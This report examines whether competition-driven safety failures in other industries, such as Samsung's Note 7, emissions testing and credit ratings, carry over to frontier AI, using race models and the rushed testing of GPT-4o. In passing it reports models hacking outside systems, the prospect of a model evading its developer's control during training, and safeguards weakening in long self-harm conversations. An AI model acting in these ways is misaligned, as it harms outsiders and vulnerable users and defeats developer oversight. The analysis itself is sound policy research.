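# Which competition-driven safety failures in other industries carry over to frontier AI

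## What a competition-driven safety failure is, and how to test whether it carries over to AI

A competition-driven safety failure is harm from a product that its maker would have made safer, or released later, if rivals had not pressed it. The best-known candidates are Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, General Motors' ignition switch, Merck's painkiller Vioxx, social media apps, the driving software of Tesla and Cruise, and Volkswagen's diesel cars. The evidence that competition contributed is stronger for some of these than for others.

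Many people who study AI worry that the same will happen with frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them, which browse, write code and act on a computer with little supervision. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, treats "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right. In this risk, developers or states race to build and deploy AI for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. A competition-driven safety failure is narrower, because harm must have happened and pressure from a rival must help to explain it.

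Much harm therefore falls outside the definition. A firm may make an engineering mistake that another six months of testing would not have caught, lie to buyers for gain, or skimp on safety with no competitor in sight, as a water company with a local monopoly does when it skips pipe inspections. These failures count only if pressure from a rival explains them. Sometimes it does, since a firm that has fallen behind has more reason to cheat. Ignored warnings are, by themselves, weak evidence of such pressure. *Organizational disasters*, a review of why institutions miss the signs of trouble, cites Vioxx but also the break-up of the space shuttle Columbia, which NASA flew with no commercial rival.

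Economists can separate competitive pressure from other reasons to hurry, at least in theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three reasons for developers to hurry: money is worth more the sooner it comes, some of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other developers, and whoever arrives first has better odds of winning the market. Only the third counts as pressure from a rival under the definition. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that set one research pace for all of them would extend this to 69 months.

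In Gan's model, the share of the added danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe. Averaging the two possible orders gives 65 percent, or 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the simulated developers would put half their computing power into research, so the contest's large share is partly a result of that choice. The order problem matters more for historical cases. When a firm faced a rival and also did not bear most of the harm it caused, each cause made the other worse, so no single percentage of the blame belongs to the rival. The definition therefore requires only a yes-or-no judgment on whether the firm would have made the product safer, or released it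 later, without the competitor.

The most direct evidence for a yes is a document in which a firm ties its own safety rule or release date to a competitor. OpenAI published such a rule in its safety framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The rule permits OpenAI to lower its standard but doesn't show that it has done so. There is also some laboratory evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent did, but this came from exploratory analysis after their preregistered hypotheses had failed.

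Competition can also reduce risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can alter the outcome, and calls for establishing the effect of competition in each setting. One expert in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* study thought the industry could make the race less intense quite easily, because developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" and the backlash after it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Although they run one of the competitors, their point about concentration of power still holds.

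### How a frontier model reaches the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding good answers, and alternate this training with tests. They then connect the model to a chat interface, filters and tools, release the result, monitor its use and issue updates. In late 2026, the main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They also compete with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which often release open weights, model files that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot recall. *The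 trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years, money that developers can earn back only by outpacing one another.

The developer does most of the safety testing itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer also decides what the results mean. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and holds the model back if that risk exceeds the level it accepts. An internal group advises on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees them.

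Outsiders have a growing but voluntary part in this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards. Earlier, on 29 September, the five American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan points out that it carries no penalties and puts no limit on speed. The United States has no approval gate for frontier models, meaning that no law requires a public authority to approve a model before release.

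AI models can be dangerous before they are released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for use by the public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 that shows why the early stages need safeguards. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and signs that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Looking for haste only in release dates would miss harm that starts in training. The episode is also a partial counterexample, since a developer in the middle of a race slowed down, at what it called great cost.

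### Four mechanisms and four questions

Four mechanisms recur in the industrial cases. In launch timing, a firm sets its release date by a rival's plans rather than by test results. A design commitment is an early choice that later becomes too expensive or too slow to reverse, even when a flaw appears. An internal warning is evidence of danger that someone in the firm raised before the public knew, and the failure occurs when managers suppress or overrule it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

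Any of these can happen without a rival. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even if the report is right, separate evidence is needed to show whether they did so out of fear of Anthropic or Google.

The test for each case has four questions:

1. What caused the harm?
2. Is that cause present in frontier AI?
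3. What eventually corrected it?
4. Does AI have that corrective?

A failure carries over to AI if its cause is present there and what corrected it elsewhere is absent or weaker.

The first question requires naming the mechanism and showing the rival's part in it. The second requires evidence from AI companies themselves, because a resemblance between a phone maker and an AI developer proves nothing about the developer.

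The third concerns what ended the harm, such as a recall, a lawsuit, a new law or a redesign, and the correction lag, which is the time from the first sign of a harm to an effective fix. Disasters have often occurred during this lag. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a 1937 medicine, a preparation of sulfanilamide, killed over 100 people. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action to improve safety standards. But lawmakers tightened the rules considerably after later crashes.

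The fourth question is the hardest because a corrective can exist in AI under the same name but work less well. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives two reasons why clinical trials and aviation are imperfect models. AI capabilities change so fast that pre-release audits struggle to keep up, and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Liability is another possible corrective, and Mills notes that President Trump and others expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep AI products safe. AI may be better off in one respect. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight-test engineer, observed in an opinion piece on lessons from aviation that engineers can repair imperfect software much faster than a flawed physical prototype.

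In an invented case, a firm that makes folding ladders plans to test a new hinge for twelve weeks. In week two its managers learn that a rival will show a lighter ladder at a trade fair in March. They stop the test in week three, and the ladder is in the shops by February. Over the summer some hinges crack and a dozen people fall. A safety agency orders a recall, and buyers return their ladders. When the firm's engineers repeat the test, the hinge fails in week seven.

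The cause is launch timing. The managers' meeting minutes link the shortened test to the trade fair, and the repeated test shows that the original plan would have caught the fault. To answer the second question, one would look for an AI developer that cut short a planned safety test after a competitor announced a model.

The recall corrected the harm because a snapped hinge is easy to see, a fall is easy to connect with it, and a ladder can go back to the shop. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do better than a recall, because it can change or withdraw the model for every user at once. A developer that has released open weights can't recall or change the copies people already have. In both situations somebody must first notice the harm, which is harder when a model has given thousands of people slightly bad advice than when a hinge breaks. The ladder failure therefore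 carries over to open-weight models, and to hosted models where the harm is hard to see. If the firm had faced no rival and stopped the test just to save laboratory fees, the same people would have fallen, but the first question would have excluded the case because competition didn't cause the failure.

This test compares AI with another industry, but it doesn't estimate how much harm the failure would cause in AI. It also misses dangers that have no precedent in other industries, such as a model that evades its developer's control during training.

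### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Samsung's phone, Boeing's airliner and Merck's painkiller are famous because they went wrong. Anyone who studies only such products will find that many were developed in a race with a rival, since most firms have competitors and most managers watch them. Suppose ten of 1,000 products released under pressure from a rival hurt people, and so did ten of another 1,000 released with no close rival. Competition would then make no difference to the rate of harm, perhaps because it made some firms skip tests and others test harder to keep their customers. A researcher who collected the ten disasters from the first group could still have ten true stories of a firm that rushed and injured its buyers.

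The same bias affects warnings. After a crash, investigators search the firm's files and find the memo that predicted it. Firms whose products worked also have alarming memos, but nobody looks for them. The memo therefore shows that the firm could have known about the danger, but not that a sensible manager would have singled it out from the others at the time.

The bias also makes correction look more dependable than it probably is, because the histories in *Frontier AI Auditing* come from industries where reform did happen. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that nobody can easily trace a single injury to the product, so it may never have led to a law or a recall that a historian could write about. Some of the harms people fear from AI are of this type.

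Case studies are still useful for finding out how a failure happened, including who knew what, which decision ruled out the safer option, and what finally made the firm stop. One well-documented case is enough to show that competition can lead to harm. Estimating how often it does requires data that include launches where nothing went wrong.

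## Does competition make products less safe?

Economists have such data for a few markets, where they can compare thousands of ordinary transactions made under more and less competition. None of these markets produces anything as complicated as an aircraft or an AI model, and quality in them usually means accuracy, not physical safety. But the data show whether people cut corners more often when a rival is close, and by roughly how much.

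### Car inspectors, credit raters and biologists

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010, at 11,423 garages. The state sets the price, so a garage can't win customers by charging less. But it can illegally pass a car that should fail, which keeps the driver coming back for repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

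Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so about one in 100 cars that should have failed got through because of the extra rival. A garage's first nearby rival had roughly three times this effect.

Garages might cluster where cars are in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage. They also compared older and newer cars, because the rules make cheating easier on older ones. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, which leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Cars from before the 2001 model year may pass with two incomplete checks, and newer cars with only one. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones.

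The researchers also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates there fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighbour. That fall is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that crowded districts differ in some way the controls missed. The comparison of older and newer cars is better evidence.

Even so, one more rival accounts for little of the cheating. Studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages falsely passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. But counting only garages within two blocks probably understates competition, since a driver can also go to a garage half a mile away. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers' real-world emissions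 that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating.

Researchers disagree about whether competition affects credit ratings at all. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition.

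Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one firm in five had a rating one step better. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the figure was one in nine. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was small, firms with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high ("investment") grades. Where its share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Their explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it brings in future profits, which a new competitor reduces.

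*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's expansion and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. An international study by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues, summarised by HKUST (2023), found that the global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. This supports Becker and Milbourn, but it can't settle which reading of Fitch's American expansion is right.

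Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied races among structural biologists to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the scientific credit. The biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60 percent more likely to be part of a race. They were also finished more than two months faster and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

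Controlling for complexity barely changed the result, which suggests that the low quality isn't just because promising proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein also compared these results with those of federally funded structural-genomics teams, whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. Only about 20 percent of these teams' structures appear in a journal, against more than 80 percent of everyone else's, so the teams have less reason to fear that someone will publish first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these teams. In a separate survey experiment across several fields, scientists led to expect strong competition reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks.

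Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. That is a lot of waste, but people can correct this kind of failure by running another experiment.

### Markets where competition did no harm

Becker and Milbourn cite two cases in which competition helped. Ratings of insurers improved when Standard & Poor's entered a market that A.M. Best had previously had to itself. Competition also had good effects among equity analysts, who forecast company earnings for investors. Investors pay the analysts indirectly, and the forecasts are short-term, so mistakes show quickly. A bond rating can't be fully judged until the bond matures, which may take ten or twenty years. Becker and Milbourn also suspect that reputation works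 best at modest levels of competition, which would fit ratings improving when a second agency enters the market and getting worse when a third does.

Commercial aviation is a much more important exception. The United States removed most federal control over fares and routes after a 1978 law, and fatal accidents per flight continued to fall in the following decades. But the rate had been falling before 1978 too, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept its authority over safety. This shows that airlines can compete hard on price while flying becomes safer, but not that competition made it safer.

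In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt, a researcher at Berkeley, asked whether aviation firms were racing to adopt AI at the expense of safety. According to Gupta's (2020) summary, he interviewed people in the industry, looked at where they used automation, and found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety. Firms used AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but didn't give it full control of flights. Military aviation was even more cautious. Airlines did face competition, and thin margins and volatile fuel prices gave them good reasons to automate.

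Firms held back partly because a crash hurts everyone in the business. Airbus once ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, and retracted it after many airlines objected. Certification is also slow and expensive, and firms were reluctant to deploy AI commercially before regulators had set standards. Hunt's evidence can't separate these two influences, because every firm had both a reputation to protect and a regulator to satisfy. Hunt also lacked a comparison group facing less competition, which Bennett and colleagues had. The report dates from 2020, when a firm willing to take risks had less to gain from AI.

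It helps to compare these markets by who loses when quality is poor and how soon anyone notices.

| Market | Effect of more competition | Who loses when quality is poor | When the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | More false passes | People who breathe the exhaust | Rarely, and not as one garage's fault |
| Credit ratings | Disputed; possibly inflated ratings | Investors, who use the ratings free | Often years later |
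| Protein structures | Faster and poorer work | Scientists who must redo it | At once, in the archive's scores |
| Equity analysis | Better quality | Investors, who pay indirectly | Soon, when the forecast comes due |
| AI in aviation | Little sign of corner-cutting | Passengers, and the whole industry | Immediately, if an aircraft crashes |

Whether competition lowers quality seems to depend at least as much on who bears the loss from poor quality as on whether buyers can see it. Hidden quality could explain the problem in credit ratings, but not in the protein archive, where anyone can look up the scores. Scientists still rush because they are rewarded more for being first than for being careful, and someone else has to redo the work. In emissions testing, customers can see what the garage provides, but they want a lenient test. In equity analysis and aviation, by contrast, the seller suffers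 fairly soon after getting something wrong. Five markets are too few to test this properly.

Frontier AI resembles different rows of the table depending on the harm. A programmer whose model writes broken code will probably notice the same day and can switch to another developer's model, so competition should make models more reliable at coding. A criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers is closer to the emissions test, because the customer gets what they want and the hospital bears most of the loss.

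### An experiment on racing

Evidence from AI developers would be more direct than an analogy with garages, but researchers can't randomly assign competitors to them. Fernández Domingos and Han instead paired people online to play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, but Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. For someone who had chosen Unsafe every time, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

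The researchers' two main predictions, registered before the experiment, were that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and players chose Unsafe at practically the same rate at both risk levels.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's previous choice. In the fullest version of the analysis, if a player had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (a coefficient of 0.607).

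The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is stronger than the paper's evidence on falling behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice, and each step behind went with correspondingly higher odds. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were no less likely to choose it again. The researchers caution that these are associations, not causal effects, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

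A bigger limitation is that the experiment varied the risk but gave every participant a rival, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely alone. It does suggest that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another, which is the danger in OpenAI's rule about rivals with weaker safeguards.

### Models of an AI race

Theorists can change the number of rivals in a model and calculate the effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, which is worth a great deal, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

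With more firms in the race, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The calculation holds the industry's total resources fixed. It compares one large laboratory with the same money split among several, so it doesn't cover a newcomer that brings its own capital.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. The firms race anyway, because dropping out would leave each of them worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that three equal firms are racing, winning is worth 100 to a firm, each would lose 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. For the winner, AGI is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. But a firm that drops out while the other two continue still faces the expected loss of 90,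 and it gives up a one-in-three chance at the prize, worth about 23 (0.7 × 100 ÷ 3). So it stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody built AGI.

This may explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep building. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, makes this point in its account of the paper. It also explains why limiting a firm's resources can backfire. When there are few firms, extra resources let each one spend more on both safety and speed, and the risk can fall. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk.

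*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar trap in a different way and calls it the "suicide region". It also includes a possible way out, which is to make developers legally liable for harm. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, but the paper argues that the same alignment failures could also cause smaller disasters, for which people could sue. Since a developer can't know in advance which kind it will cause, fear of a lawsuit should deter both. Liability would make the seller bear the loss, as seems to happen in aviation but not in emissions testing.

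In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose once and can't react to each other. Real developers watch one another constantly, and this can help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. A firm gains from continuing as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If another month would raise profits by 3 percent and add a 2 percent chance of losing everything, the firm continues. If the added chance were 4 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too.

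If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, competition does only limited damage in this model. The firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, but they do eventually stop unless the profits from continuing always outweigh the danger. In several versions Fudenberg and Koh worked out, the earliest and latest possible stopping points are close together. But if news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. A firm also has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may be reckless enough never to stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help in that case, since it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

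In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that research can handle. If the danger is low relative to the profits, both firms race. If it is high, self-interest is enough to make the leader wait for safety research to catch up, without government involvement. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, so two firms with identical incentives might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do.

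These models show which conditions matter, but none of them measures those conditions at real companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume an enormous prize for being first, whereas several developers currently sell competing models side by side. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms worry only about their own profits, so firms that also cared about the public would hold back more readily. Outsiders could check one condition in their second model, the time a developer keeps a new capability to itself before releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting.

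## The Galaxy Note 7 and AI releases timed against a rival

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note, a phone with an unusually large screen, in 2011. It had little competition in expensive large-screen phones until Apple released the iPhone 6 Plus in 2014. Samsung then moved the next Note's launch from September to August 2015, a few weeks before Apple's launch. It still lost customers to Apple, and replaced the head of its phone business that December.

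Early in 2016 Samsung's managers heard that the next iPhone would look much like the previous two. Lee and Lee describe what followed in *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone*, a Bloomberg report from that September based mostly on unnamed sources. New phone chief D.J. Koh and other executives saw a chance to leap ahead of Apple. They brought forward the launch of the Note 7 and pushed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines, even though the phone had many new features. One supplier said that Samsung's staff kept changing their minds about specifications, and that some slept in the office to avoid the commute.

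### Seven weeks on sale

Samsung unveiled the Note 7 on 3 August 2016, ten days earlier in the year than its predecessor and about five weeks before Apple showed the iPhone 7. The phone went on sale on 19 August, and owners were soon posting pictures of charred handsets. On 2 September, Samsung offered to replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped. It first told people to switch their phones off, but a few days later it offered a software patch against overheating, which implied that they could keep using them.

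The official American recall followed on 15 September and covered about a million phones. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016), lists 92 reports of overheating, 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, including fires in cars and a garage.

Samsung blamed batteries from its affiliate Samsung SDI and fitted the replacement phones with batteries from another supplier, Amperex. Some of the replacements caught fire too. Samsung stopped making, selling and exchanging the phone on 10 October, 52 days after the first sale (Samsung, 2016). Three days later, the recall grew to 1.9 million phones in the United States, including the replacements. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating in total but only 13 of burns, so the September figures were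 evidently revised.

The recall cost Samsung $5.3 billion in operating profit. It also worked unusually well. CPSC chairman Elliot Kaye reported a 97 percent response rate (*Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, 2017) and complained that many other recalls reach dangerously few owners. He added that Samsung had assigned more people to this one investigation than his whole agency employed.

### Two faults that Samsung's tests missed

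The Note 7's battery contained two long metal foils, one positive and one negative, with a thin insulating separator between them. The manufacturer wound these layers into a flat roll and sealed it in a pouch. If the foils touch, the battery short-circuits and heats up. The heat can start chemical reactions that release flammable gas and more heat.

*Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* (Humrick, 2017) explains that the two suppliers' batteries short-circuited for different reasons. Samsung SDI's pouch was too tight in one corner. It bent the negative foil there and stretched the separator, which could then fail. Amperex's pouch had enough room, but poor welding left sharp points on the positive side that could reach the neighbouring negative foil. Some of its batteries also lacked a piece of insulating tape. Both designs packed a lot of energy into a small space, which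 made any short circuit more dangerous.

Samsung based this account on its own tests of 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and on studies by outside firms it had hired. In an independent study, *Looking Deeper into the Galaxy (Note 7)*, Loveridge, Remy and colleagues (2018) scanned one battery and took it apart. They found folded corners, cracked coating and an unusually thin separator, which fits Samsung's account of the first fault, though one battery can't show how common the fault was.

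Samsung had tested the batteries in its own laboratory before launch. Phones sold through the big American carriers needed battery certification from one of 28 laboratories approved by CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. Time, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Samsung was the only manufacturer to get this certification from an in-house laboratory. Apple used outside laboratories. According to IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab*, Samsung had used its own laboratory since 2009, and its testers found nothing wrong with either the original phones or the replacements.

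That arrangement was an obvious conflict of interest, but it may not be why Samsung missed the faults. According to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*, an X-ray would have revealed the first fault and taking a battery apart would have revealed the second. Samsung's quality checks included neither, so an outside laboratory running the same checks could easily have passed the batteries too.

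Samsung also would probably not have seen a fire by trying out more phones, so it needed to look for the defect directly. The September figures amount to about one reported case of overheating per 11,000 phones. If Samsung had put 1,000 phones through the same few weeks of ordinary use, it would have had roughly a 9 percent chance of seeing at least one overheat.

### How much of the haste was due to Apple

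Samsung declined to say whether it had moved the launch because of the iPhone. It told Lee and Lee that it sets dates by "the readiness of the product for the market". Fortune (2016) reported that Chang Sea-Jin, a business professor who has written a history of Samsung, thought the company might have overexerted itself trying to pre-empt Apple, but he was guessing from outside. MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7’s Fiery End* relays another explanation, from the New York Times, that a top-down culture had made executives too eager to meet deadlines and impress their superiors. Both explanations could be true, because the deadline those executives were eager to meet could have been chosen to pre-empt Apple.

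Some evidence points the other way. An executive at one phone carrier told Lee and Lee that his team received the Note 7 in May and had the usual time to test it, though the team concentrated on the antenna and data speeds. The second fault is also harder to blame on the August launch. TechRadar's *Here’s why the Samsung Galaxy Note 7 batteries caught fire and exploded* links it to the sudden increase in production of replacement batteries. If that is right, Samsung hurried mainly because of the recall, although it must also have worried about owners switching to the new iPhone.

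Apple probably influenced the launch date, but it is much less certain that a later launch would have prevented the fires. After the recall, Samsung added an eight-point battery check, including X-rays and disassembly, and said the new procedures would not significantly delay its next phone, the Galaxy S8, so the missing tests took little time. Perhaps an unhurried team would have thought of them, but ten more days of the old tests would probably have changed nothing. The Note 7 counts as a competition-driven safety failure only if the hurry kept people from asking what their tests couldn't detect.

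### GPT-4o and one week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. Google's annual developer event began the next day.

Three people familiar with the launch told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a date in May and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. According to the report, the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons.

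A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Samsung doesn't seem to have had a similar fallback. The plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without having to release the newest version, provided the tests could detect the danger and somebody had time to read the results. But the team had also warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have limited time to read them.

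A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The company also promised to allow more time in future. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates.

There is therefore good evidence, some of it from OpenAI's own staff, that OpenAI set its release date before it had the test results. The evidence that it did so because of Google is weaker. The most specific version of the claim about Google is in a lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the family's legal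 team said it would prove the company had rushed the product to market.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to the day before, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports". The Post's reporting supports the one-week figure but doesn't mention months of planned tests or Google's event. Internal emails about the launch date could settle whether OpenAI chose it because of Google's event.

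The tests that OpenAI hurried in May 2024 also concerned catastrophic risks, not conversations with distressed teenagers. Even if the company rushed them to beat Google, it doesn't follow that the rush contributed to Adam Raine's death.

The lawyers' second argument about testing is closer to the story of Samsung's batteries. They cite results that OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5 in August 2025. When testers asked GPT-4o for self-harm instructions in a single message, it scored 100 percent on safety. In conversations of several turns, its score fell to 73.5 percent. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages, although it had built the model for long conversations. The second test may also have used harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI wrote that same month that its safeguards can become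 less reliable in long exchanges.

If the lawyers are right, OpenAI's testers missed a fault because they ran the wrong kind of test, as Samsung's testers did. More time would have helped OpenAI only if its testers had used it to try longer conversations.

In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also said the parents' lawyers had quoted selectively from his chats. According to Times of AI, the company argued that GPT-4o had gone through extensive mental-health evaluations before launch. A lawyer for the family replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence of rushed testing (Asianet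 Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had combined several such cases into one California proceeding. By September, the company faced more than 50 consumer-harm suits of various kinds, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026).

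### Shorter tests and safety rules that depend on rivals

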